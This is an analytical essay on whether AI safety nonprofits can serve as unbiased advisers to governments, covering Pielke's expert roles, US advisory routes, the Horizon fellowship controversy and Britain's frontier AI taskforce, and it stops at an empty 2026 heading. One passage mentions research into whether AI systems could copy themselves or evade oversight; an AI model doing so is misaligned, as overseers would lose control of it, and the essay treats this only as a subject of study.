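# AI safety organisations as trusted, unbiased advisers to governments

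## What does it mean to give a government unbiased advice?

AI safety organisations are nonprofit groups that work mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Some campaign in public for new laws. Others want officials of any party to trust them as advisers, so that a senator's aide or a civil servant will call them to find out what a new model can do or what a bill would change. Such advisers have to be unbiased in some sense, but it is not obvious what "unbiased" could mean for a group with a mission.

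AI safety organisations have an opening to advise governments because governments lack knowledge of AI. Officials must decide whether to test advanced AI, restrict it or leave it alone, while most of the people who understand the systems work for the companies that build them. *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) reports three views of the problem. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that governments often do not know what questions to ask, and that companies have distinct knowledge of what models can do and how well safety tests work. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group that favours the industry, warned that rules written without the companies would be uninformed. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which opposes corporate influence on government, wanted officials to get all the information they could from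 the companies but keep them out of the drafting. None of the three disputed that the companies hold information the government needs.

The US government has little expertise of its own to set against this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November 2026, the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An AI safety organisation can give officials technical knowledge without having a product to sell, though whether they should rely on it is a separate question.

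### Four roles for an expert

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, provides terms for discussing unbiased advice. He classifies experts by how they affect a decision maker's range of choices.

A *pure scientist* does research for its own sake and has no direct dealings with policy. Pielke doubts that many exist, since research money usually comes with expectations of relevance. A *science arbiter* answers factual questions that a decision maker asks. Pielke gave the approval of vaccines as an example in a podcast from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023). An *issue advocate* uses evidence to narrow the choice, often to one preferred policy. An *honest broker* sets out or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision maker. In the online series *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke compares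 the broker to a travel website, which lists possible trips and lets the customer pick one.

Pielke thinks a healthy democracy needs advocacy, but he objects to the *stealth issue advocate*, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

Which role fits depends on how far people share the values at stake and how uncertain the facts are. Pielke imagines fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming and must decide whether to go down to the basement. Everyone wants to live, so good information about the tornado's path more or less settles what to do. The same fifty people must then decide whether their community should permit abortion, and no measurement will bring them to agree. Under "tornado politics", with shared values and low uncertainty, an expert can stay a pure scientist or act as arbiter, because the facts largely determine the decision. Under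 "abortion politics", the facts cannot do this, and an expert who wants to take part must either argue for an option or lay out the options. The economist Pannell (2007), in *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, concluded that science "can help resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values".

On advanced AI, people share some goals and disagree about others. Hardly anyone wants a model to help a stranger make a biological weapon, but people disagree about how much delay, expense and state power to accept in order to reduce a danger whose size nobody knows. In *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book, the law professor Adler (2007) notes that research can inform a judgement about how cautious to be but cannot justify caution by itself. An adviser who tells a government that "the science" demands a precautionary law has therefore added a value judgement, even if the law is a good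 one.

A hostile review in American Scientist (2008) objected that the typology's line between two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows. Burning carbon, for example, looked like a lifestyle choice until climate science changed that. The reviewer also denied that experts always help by offering more options. In Britain, the Warnock report of 1984 proposed allowing research on human embryos only up to fourteen days, and this negotiated limit calmed a dispute that more options might have prolonged. A panel might do the same for AI by agreeing on the level of capability at which state testing of models should begin. So the broker's role is not the best one in every dispute. The objection doesn't weaken Pielke's case against stealth, though, because the Warnock committee made its recommendation openly.

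### One question, four answers

Suppose an official asks whether the state should test advanced models before their release. A pure scientist would keep publishing research into how dangerous abilities arise in models, and the official would have to find the papers and work out how they bear on the question.

A science arbiter would set aside what the government should do and ask for a question that evidence can answer, such as whether existing tests can catch a dangerous model within a month. Part of the answer comes from Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps without prompting). He told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods checked only the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake made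 along the way. This is useful to the official and favours neither side, since one reader will conclude that the state must build better tests and another that compulsory testing would be premature.

An issue advocate would recommend a policy, such as the American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, for a 30-day review that the agency could extend by another 30 days. Developers could generally release a model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline. A lobbyist who urged the official to oppose the bill would also be an issue advocate.

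An honest broker would put that bill beside its rivals and describe what each would cost and leave undone. In the autumn of 2026 the list would have included at least these:

- **Voluntary access.** President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a scheme under which developers may show the government a covered model for up to 30 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that they "are not required to".
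- **A power to block.** Senate negotiators were drafting a bill with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported. It would also override state AI laws.
- **A narrower power to block.** Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, proposed that the government could halt a model only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. Federal judges would decide, with advice from independent evaluators whom the companies might pay, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.
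- **Private testing only.** Outside firms already evaluate models. Gottheimer says that they lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the state, and the companies can restrict their access.

A stealth advocate could use every fact in that list and still tell the official that the evidence leaves only one responsible course.

Even someone who compiles a list of options honestly may leave out a ban on the most dangerous systems, or the option of doing nothing, because they think it absurd. Pielke accepts that individual experts have such biases and rarely know everything relevant, and he concludes that committees do both arbitration and brokering best, ideally in authoritative bodies with good connections to policymakers. This conclusion is awkward for an AI safety organisation because its staff tend to share a view of the problem.

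### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Officials may ignore advice even when it is fair. David Cash and colleagues studied why some expert knowledge influences decisions and some does not, in a 2002 working paper and then in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). They found that the intended users must see the information as credible, salient and legitimate, all at the same time. Information is *credible* if it seems to meet scientific and technical standards. It is *salient* if it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives in time. It is *legitimate* if the process that produced it seems fair and took account of the values and concerns of different parties.

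Advice that lacks salience, credibility or legitimacy can fail even if it has the other two. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) cites the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which governments largely ignored because its scientists had asked questions of little interest to them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries challenged its process, which included few scientists from those countries.

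An adviser who improves one attribute of its advice often weakens another. If an AI safety organisation meets a Senate office every week to learn which clause of a testing bill is in dispute, its briefings become more salient, but staff on the other side begin to regard it as that office's research arm. It could recover some credibility through peer review, but the paper might then appear a year after the vote. If it invites AI companies, civil rights groups and state officials to help frame the work, more people will accept the process as fair. The report may then become too broad to help with the disputed clause, or look like a bargain between interests.

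These trade-offs do not always hold. In south-western Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a computer model of a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists built the model under their own peer review. A local water manager and an agricultural adviser, each answerable to several parties, carried messages between the two groups. Cash and colleagues judge that this arrangement raised all three attributes to a sufficient level, but they admit they have no general formula for doing so. Their evidence comes from case studies of water, crops, fisheries and climate forecasts. The Nebraska work grew over decades from the 1970s, whereas an adviser on AI may have only weeks.

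All three tests rely on an audience's judgement, and different audiences judge differently. The tests help to predict whether officials will take advice, but a skilful advocate could pass all three with a slanted brief. An official who wants to know whether the advice is fair therefore has to check something else.

### Independent, impartial, nonpartisan, neutral

People use "independent", "impartial", "nonpartisan" and "neutral" almost interchangeably to praise an adviser, but the words have different meanings. An organisation is *independent* if no funder, company, party or government controls it. It gives *impartial* advice if it judges evidence and options by the same standard, whichever side they help. A *nonpartisan* organisation takes no party's side. Being *neutral* is the most demanding of the four, since it requires having no position on the question in dispute.

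An organisation can have one of these qualities and lack the others. A group funded by thousands of small donations may be independent of everyone and still quote only the studies it likes. A group can also be bipartisan, meaning that it works with people and politicians of both main US parties, and still promote its own agenda. Bipartisan spending did not make Leading the Future, the pro-AI political committee with which Leamer's group is affiliated, any more neutral about regulation. Chalfant noted that the committee backed five House Democrats in one week of April 2026 and planned to spend on candidates from both parties.

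CAISI illustrates the difference between independence and impartiality. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the centre's leaders closer. Critics fear that the administration could now alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the industry. Their concern is about independence, and nobody quoted in either report showed that a test result had changed. The centre's scientists may be measuring models as fairly as before, but since the centre no longer publishes, outsiders cannot compare its results with anyone else's. Independence matters because it removes one reason to suspect bias, although it does not make advice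 impartial.

Advice can also be biased by its choice of topics, even when every sentence is accurate. Suppose an organisation sends an official ten accurate briefings in a year on biological weapons and on models that escape human control, but none on discrimination, lost jobs or what compliance would cost a small developer. The official would come away thinking the first two problems matter more, though the organisation never argued for that ranking. Cash and colleagues say that legitimacy depends partly on the choice of which problems and solutions to consider, and the reviewer in American Scientist complained that values hidden in scientific priorities often escape debate. A government's own choice of emphasis can have the same effect. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration's framing of model safety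 as a national security matter overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

The choice of sources can have a similar effect. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looks for Pielke's roles in public comments to US agencies. It argues that a comment that draws mainly on its author's own work, however many sources it cites, narrows the evidence presented to the regulator.

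No adviser can cover everything, and there is nothing wrong with a group specialising in catastrophic risk. But the group misleads officials if it lets them mistake its speciality for a survey of the field. A sentence at the top stating each briefing's scope could prevent much of that, though it would not tell officials how the missing subjects compare with those covered.

### The mission objection

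AI safety organisations exist because their founders and funders already believe that the risk from advanced AI is grave. On one view, this disqualifies them as unbiased advisers. Adler describes the honest broker as someone with "no stake or stated interest in the outcome", and an organisation whose purpose is to reduce a risk has both. Even before anyone writes any advice, the belief influences who applies to work there and which projects seem worth doing, so mistakes will tend to lean the same way and few colleagues will be inclined to catch them. The organisation would also have less reason to exist if it found that the danger was small.

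Strong conviction can also push advisers towards bias. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether scientists who fear that inaction endangers society are morally obliged to promote the policies they think follow from their findings. Advisers who expect a catastrophe may feel they are failing in their duty if they give an official a balanced list of options, so the most sincere advisers may be the most tempted to slant the list.

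The usual reply is that a doctor can want the patient to live and still report a test result fairly. Nobody asks doctors to be neutral between recovery and death. If anything, wanting the patient to recover gives them a reason to be accurate, because an exaggerated diagnosis leads to needless surgery. Pielke, by Adler's account, similarly expects members of government advisory panels to have political commitments but holds that these should not affect their assessment of the science.

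The comparison is good, though limited, because it shows that the objection confuses neutrality with impartiality. An organisation with a mission cannot be neutral about whether the risk deserves attention, but it can still apply the same standard to welcome and unwelcome evidence. The objection is also too broad, since it would disqualify nearly everyone who knows the subject, including AI companies, which have a commercial stake, and academics, who have theories to defend. An official who refused to hear anyone with a commitment would be left with the ignorance that Chilukuri describes.

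But the doctor has advantages that an AI safety organisation lacks. Doctors see many patients, often learn within weeks whether a diagnosis was right, and did not take up medicine because they already believed a particular patient was ill. An AI safety organisation may be more like a clinic set up to treat a single disease, whose staff are honest but still find the disease more often than other doctors would. Doctor and patient also largely agree on the goal, whereas the public has to weigh safety from AI against growth, military strength and freedom from state control, and a good doctor leaves that kind of decision to the patient.

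The strength of the reply therefore depends on what the official asks. It is strongest for narrow questions whose answers other people can check, such as whether a given model helps a novice to make a pathogen. Suppose an organisation that favours compulsory testing finds that a much-feared model helps no more than a textbook. If it publishes that result as promptly and prominently as it would have published the opposite one, it has behaved as the doctor does, and its mission has done the official no harm. The reply is much weaker when the official asks how likely a catastrophe is, or how much economic growth to give up to avoid one. No early result will correct a mistaken forecast, and the second question is about values as much as facts. An organisation can still answer both honestly by saying openly that it is giving its own view and by referring the official to capable people who disagree.

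## By what routes does advice reach policymakers in Washington?

Most of the people in Congress who receive advice on AI are unelected aides who also cover several other subjects. Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (2026) that in October 2026 no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. Technical knowledge usually comes from committee staff, who prepare briefings that members' own aides adapt to their member's priorities. The majority party hires most of the committee staff. Democrats won both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so from January they will choose most of the few AI specialists in Congress. Advisers who know only the Republican staff will have to build new relationships.

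Many congressional aides do not know what advice on AI to ask for. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, says aides come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Companies supply much of the missing knowledge through briefings. Congress once had its own advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s. Committee heads requested all of the roughly 750 reports the office wrote in 23 years, and a politically balanced board of legislators approved them. A technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, but Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it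 only "better than nothing".

Outside organisations advise policymakers by publishing reports, briefing officials in private, testifying at hearings, answering agencies' requests for comment, and helping to place experts on government staff.

### Reports and private briefings

An organisation that publishes a report normally chooses the subject and then has to find readers. The Office of Technology Assessment had less trouble finding them, because a committee had asked for each report before work began. Anyone can check a published report, including people who disagree with it, but it may appear when no office is interested in its subject.

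A private briefing can be better timed. An aide calls a researcher about a bill, or the researcher asks for a meeting, and the aide gets an hour's explanation, a memo or comments on a draft. People outside the meeting can't correct the advice. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes a case from April 2023 involving Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that has long advised the US government. Alstott had written a detailed plan for licensing the development of advanced AI. He told several members of a network of policy groups that he had shared it with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. A RAND spokesman later said the plan was not yet final.

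That is an ordinary reason for discretion, and an adviser who wants both parties' trust should approach both. But a RAND scientist had given the aides a policy recommendation that RAND had not issued, and opponents of licensing had no public text to respond to.

Officials cannot always tell from an organisation's name whether it recommends policies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, publishes research and sends experts to testify. It opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Most of the funder's money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET also recommends policies, as a spokeswoman indicated when she told Politico that the centre had full discretion over its research and "the recommendations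 we make".

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes itself as a nonpartisan think tank. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* says that fellows' work includes research to support "actionable policy", technical guidelines and the review of legislative drafts. Reviewing a draft can be close to what Pielke calls science arbitration if the reviewer only points out that a definition would miss the models it is meant to cover, but it becomes advocacy once the reviewer proposes stricter duties.

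RAND's people also recommend policies. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, called for licensing in testimony to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. The Center for a New American Security told Politico that it takes no institutional positions, but its researcher Paul Scharre has argued for licensing too. A think tank can reasonably let its scholars disagree with one another, but an aide who hears that the institution takes no position may assume that the researcher they are meeting has none either.

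### Testimony

Committees decide whom to invite to hearings, so an adviser who wants to testify can do little more than become known to the staff who draw up the witness list. Witnesses submit a written statement and answer questions on the public record. Members use the answers to question other witnesses or justify a bill, and committee staff may use the statement when drafting a bill.

In September 2023, Alstott and CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the long-term risks of AI. The Republican senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His words suggest that the witnesses confirmed a fear he already had, so the episode is poor evidence that testimony changes minds.

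Testimony is open to rebuttal, unlike a private briefing, but the committee also chooses who is there to rebut it. Lawmakers' time is limited too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that advisers on technology feel they get "one shot" before Congress stops paying attention. If so, a hearing about future catastrophes may use up time that lawmakers would have given to discrimination or privacy.

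### Responses to official consultations

Federal agencies seek advice through public consultations. An agency that wants to make a rule must generally publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also ask for information before they have drafted anything. Agency staff read the comments. Most agencies also post them online, which makes this the easiest route for outsiders to study.

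Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets at ten agencies. Each docket was an agency's file on one AI-related proposal or request for information. They kept 2,664 comments after dropping those under two pages, near-identical copies from mass campaigns and files with no usable text. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers tested its accuracy on comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter using a statistical model that held comment length constant.

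Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations did. A typical business comment of average length cited about four sources, while a civil society comment of the same length cited about nine, or 2.3 times as many. Universities cited about as many as civil society groups. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as the firms they often represent, and drew on legal and government documents, whereas the firms relied mostly on websites. These results count against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with more technical evidence than anyone else can supply, at least in public comments.

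More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, both organisations and individuals, cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. An AI safety organisation that mostly cites its own reports therefore can't defend the practice by saying that only companies do it.

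About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not passed peer review when the comment was submitted. About 44% of these preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by the time of the study. Citing preprints let commenters include much of the newest work on AI, but it meant asking officials to rely on findings that other specialists might not yet have checked.

Tran and colleagues measured the evidence that commenters supplied but not its influence, which they had no way to measure. Many of the proposals had not yet led to a regulation, so there was no final text to compare with the comments. Their count also gives every citation equal weight, whether the writer relied on the source, mentioned it in passing or attacked it. Even if a final rule had matched a comment, the agency might have held that view from the start.

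Earlier research gives reason to doubt that more citations mean more influence. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. Other studies find that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules, so a civil society group could supply twice the evidence and still fail to get the rule it wants. However, in a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

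The study's suggestion that civil society groups act as honest brokers is also less well supported than its counts. The argument is that these groups leave more options open because they cite many kinds of source. However, a brief arguing for a single policy can also cite statutes, government reports and journal articles. Telling a broker from an advocate would require knowing which options each comment described and how fairly, and the data do not record that.

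### Placing experts inside government

An expert who works in a policymaker's office may write the memos that aides would otherwise have to choose to take from outside advisers. Lars Erik Schonander briefed congressional staff for FAI before TechCongress, a nonprofit that has put 140 technologists into congressional offices, arranged for him to spend a year with the Senate Small Business Committee. There he helped draft proposals for renewing a federal research programme. He said in Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that it had felt odd to recommend policy without having worked on Capitol Hill.

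The Horizon Institute for Public Service does similar work for AI and biotechnology, and also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had helped recruit staff for CSET. He found that people who understood the technology often had no policy experience and were risky to hire, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He had never run a nonprofit, so Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, agreed to run the fellowship as a trial.

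In January 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows. According to its grant record, which lists each fellow's name and host, ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Horizon became a separate organisation later that year.

Applicants for the 2027 Horizon fellowship answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They should know their technology well but need no policy experience. Selected fellows train part-time from January to March, mostly online, in how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. In April and May they approach offices they want to join. Horizon makes introductions and coaches them for interviews, but fellows choose where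 to apply and the final decision is the host's. Nearly all find a post. Placements can last up to two years, and the most junior fellows can be placed only at think tanks.

Horizon pays its fellows' salaries. For 2027 it offers $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to most others and at least $190,000 to a new class of senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. The host supervises and directs all their work. Horizon also runs a faster scheme that puts experienced people into executive branch offices.

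The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026 and was training another 35, its largest group so far, according to one of its job advertisements. Over 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, including at the State Department and on a national commission on biotechnology. The figure in the previous year's call was 100%, but that included graduate study. About two-thirds of TechCongress's alumni have gone into public service or nonprofits. The two programmes' figures are not strictly comparable, because the programmes use different categories and may attract people with different plans. Horizon's figures suggest that a fellowship of a year or two often leads to a longer career in policy or government, so any effect on policy, good or bad, can outlast the placement.

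Horizon has widened its funding since 2022. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the most, at $11.8 million. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists donors.

### The controversy over Horizon

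In October 2023 Politico alleged that a funder with firm views about AI was paying the salaries of people who helped Congress write rules for it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

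The offices' answers left the fellows' influence unclear. Martin Heinrich's office said the senator made his own policy decisions and senior aides supervised the fellow. Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

Critics also charged that the network drew attention away from present harms. Coefficient Giving has close links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about AI catastrophes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect problems caused by existing systems, such as bias, misinformation and threats to copyright and privacy. This could happen if most of the free experts available to lawmakers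 specialised in the same few dangers.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship pursues no policy goals, that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and that fellows disagree about those risks. The early documents only partly support him. A page updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the programme's page from the same period, also sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Selecting fellows by interest, though different from selecting them by belief, still affects which subjects they know best.

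Fellows have also worked on subjects far from extinction. One helped run the health department's programme for free Covid tests and masks, and others have worked on auditing AI tools for equity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Politico did not publish a count of all fellows' assignments by subject, which would test the charge better than examples from either side.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because the funder had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The funder denied any financial motive and said that strict rules would burden those companies most. Stretton wanted to bar congressional fellows from issues on which their funder has specific policy interests. That would remove the conflict, but it would also stop most of Horizon's AI fellows from working on the subject they were hired for.

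David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon already named its fellows and their hosts on its website, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from its first funder.

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, returned to the subject with a charge about one policy, limits on sales of advanced chips to China. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed out that many effective altruists support these limits. Horizon's own profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another as researching them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who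 had hosted a fellow, had introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips.

The two profiles show that fellows worked on a policy that many of the movement's supporters favour. The Banks case shows much less, because his office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and many security hawks with no link to effective altruism want the same controls. To show influence, the Examiner would have needed a draft that the fellow had changed, or an account from someone in the office. The Examiner counted fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, which makes it hard to argue that Horizon serves one party.

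Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that hosts alone direct the fellows' work. Its written rules also require it to refuse money from a prospective donor who seems to want particular policy outcomes from the fellowship. These rules protect fellows from instructions by Horizon or its donors, and they give the host more control than it would have over an outside adviser. However, they do not determine who applies or which fields the programme covers. Demand from hosts does not prove that the mix of expertise is right either, because an office may gladly accept a free biosecurity expert when it would have spent its own money on someone who knew copyright law.

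Kosar, who thinks such fellowships do good overall, asked in Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise it could hire itself. Zwetsloot largely agreed, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships were too small to meet the need and that the government should have permanent experts on its own staff.

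## How has it been done in Britain, the EU and international bodies?

In 2023 the British government hired AI specialists onto its own staff, as Zwetsloot would later recommend that the United States do. Many came from AI safety organisations. Governments later appointed some of the same people to draft a European regulatory code and an international scientific report.

### Britain in 2023

The British government's white paper on AI, published in March 2023, mentioned existential risks only briefly, as "high impact, low probability". By September the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was raising them in speeches. He had also set up a £100 million taskforce to assess advanced AI and called an international summit on AI safety.

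Two nonprofits were close to the government at the time. Former civil servants had founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank on extreme risks, in 2020. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had grown out of Oxford University. In July 2023 the two groups published a paper with academics and staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It explored how to regulate the most capable models, including through licensing. CLTR presented it at 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's advisers on AI and two senior officials of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). CLTR's head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was informally advising several DSIT teams and arranging to work there one day a week. GovAI's head of policy, Markus Anderljung, had been a specialist adviser to the Cabinet Office.

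In September the government announced that the summit would concentrate on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. Sunak was also in close contact with the heads of the AI companies, and two open letters that spring had put extinction in the headlines, so it is unclear how much the briefing influenced this choice. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said groups like these had petitioned the government for years. "I'm not sure we've gotten any better at it," he said. "I just think the world's gotten worse."

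The clearer influence was through recruitment. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the taskforce in June, DSIT employed one researcher on frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a team with more than 50 years of combined experience. Its members had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and two American AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Both of those organisations were also outside partners, as were ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests models for catastrophic risks, and Jeff Alstott's team at RAND. Alstott had shared his licensing plan with congressional aides a few months earlier. By the second progress report (Hogarth, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*), the team had 150 years of combined experience and the taskforce had 11 partners.

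Hogarth argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework". He was asking for independence from the companies. The government had created the taskforce on the assumption that frontier models deserved the state's attention, so the taskforce was not neutral on that question.

Organisations that stayed outside government had to rely on ordinary persuasion. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, sent Sunak its advice for the summit in an open letter.

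### The criticism

Journalists and academics soon asked whose agenda the taskforce served. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023), an investigation by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens, examined its members' ties. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped plan the research, had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism. Paul Christiano, another member of the advisory board, had worked at OpenAI, and DSIT did not answer when The Citizens asked whether he still had a financial interest in the company.

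The investigation documented ties but did not show that any of them had changed a decision. It also combined the suspicion that members would protect AI companies with the suspicion that they would exaggerate distant dangers, though each needs separate evidence. A person might do both, and some critics think that fear of future AI benefits the companies, but a grant from an effective altruist funder is not evidence of loyalty to DeepMind. The department's silence was harder to defend, because the taskforce had promised that appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest and officials would not explain what that meant in practice.

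Some of the unease came from within the field. Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had reservations about seconding staff from such groups to government because of their connections to the companies. He said that with ties that deep, "we can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars." Whittlestone said she shared the concern about companies dominating the debate and had pressed for more independent experts at the summit.

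Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, objected to the choice of subject. Like Raji in the United States, she feared that officials would neglect present harms such as bias, and she wanted them to hear from the communities that AI already affected. The government denied that its policy was narrow. But none of the seven people first named to the advisory board came from a civil rights group or a trade union. Three held national security posts, two were AI researchers, and the others were Clifford and a family doctor.

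### From safety to security

After the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*) and had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead work on AI's effects on society. A Labour government took office that July and kept the institute.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply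 concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said the narrower scope could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed.

The AI Security Institute's remit suggests that AI safety organisations kept their influence after it was renamed. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain could not ignore this. The institute's website still lists research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control them if they do not, and whether they could copy themselves or evade oversight. AI safety organisations had brought these questions to the taskforce in 2023. Officials dropped the subjects that the taskforce's critics had wanted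 to add, although some research on AI's influence over people continued.

The priorities survived under a new government, but it is harder to say how much credit the organisations deserve. Kyle justified the change by pointing to 18 months of rising capability in areas that matter to national security, and the advisory board had included security officials from the start, who had their own reasons to care about bioweapons and hacking. The work on loss of control is better evidence of the organisations' influence, because it was their speciality and not a traditional concern of the security services.

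### UK AISI in 2026

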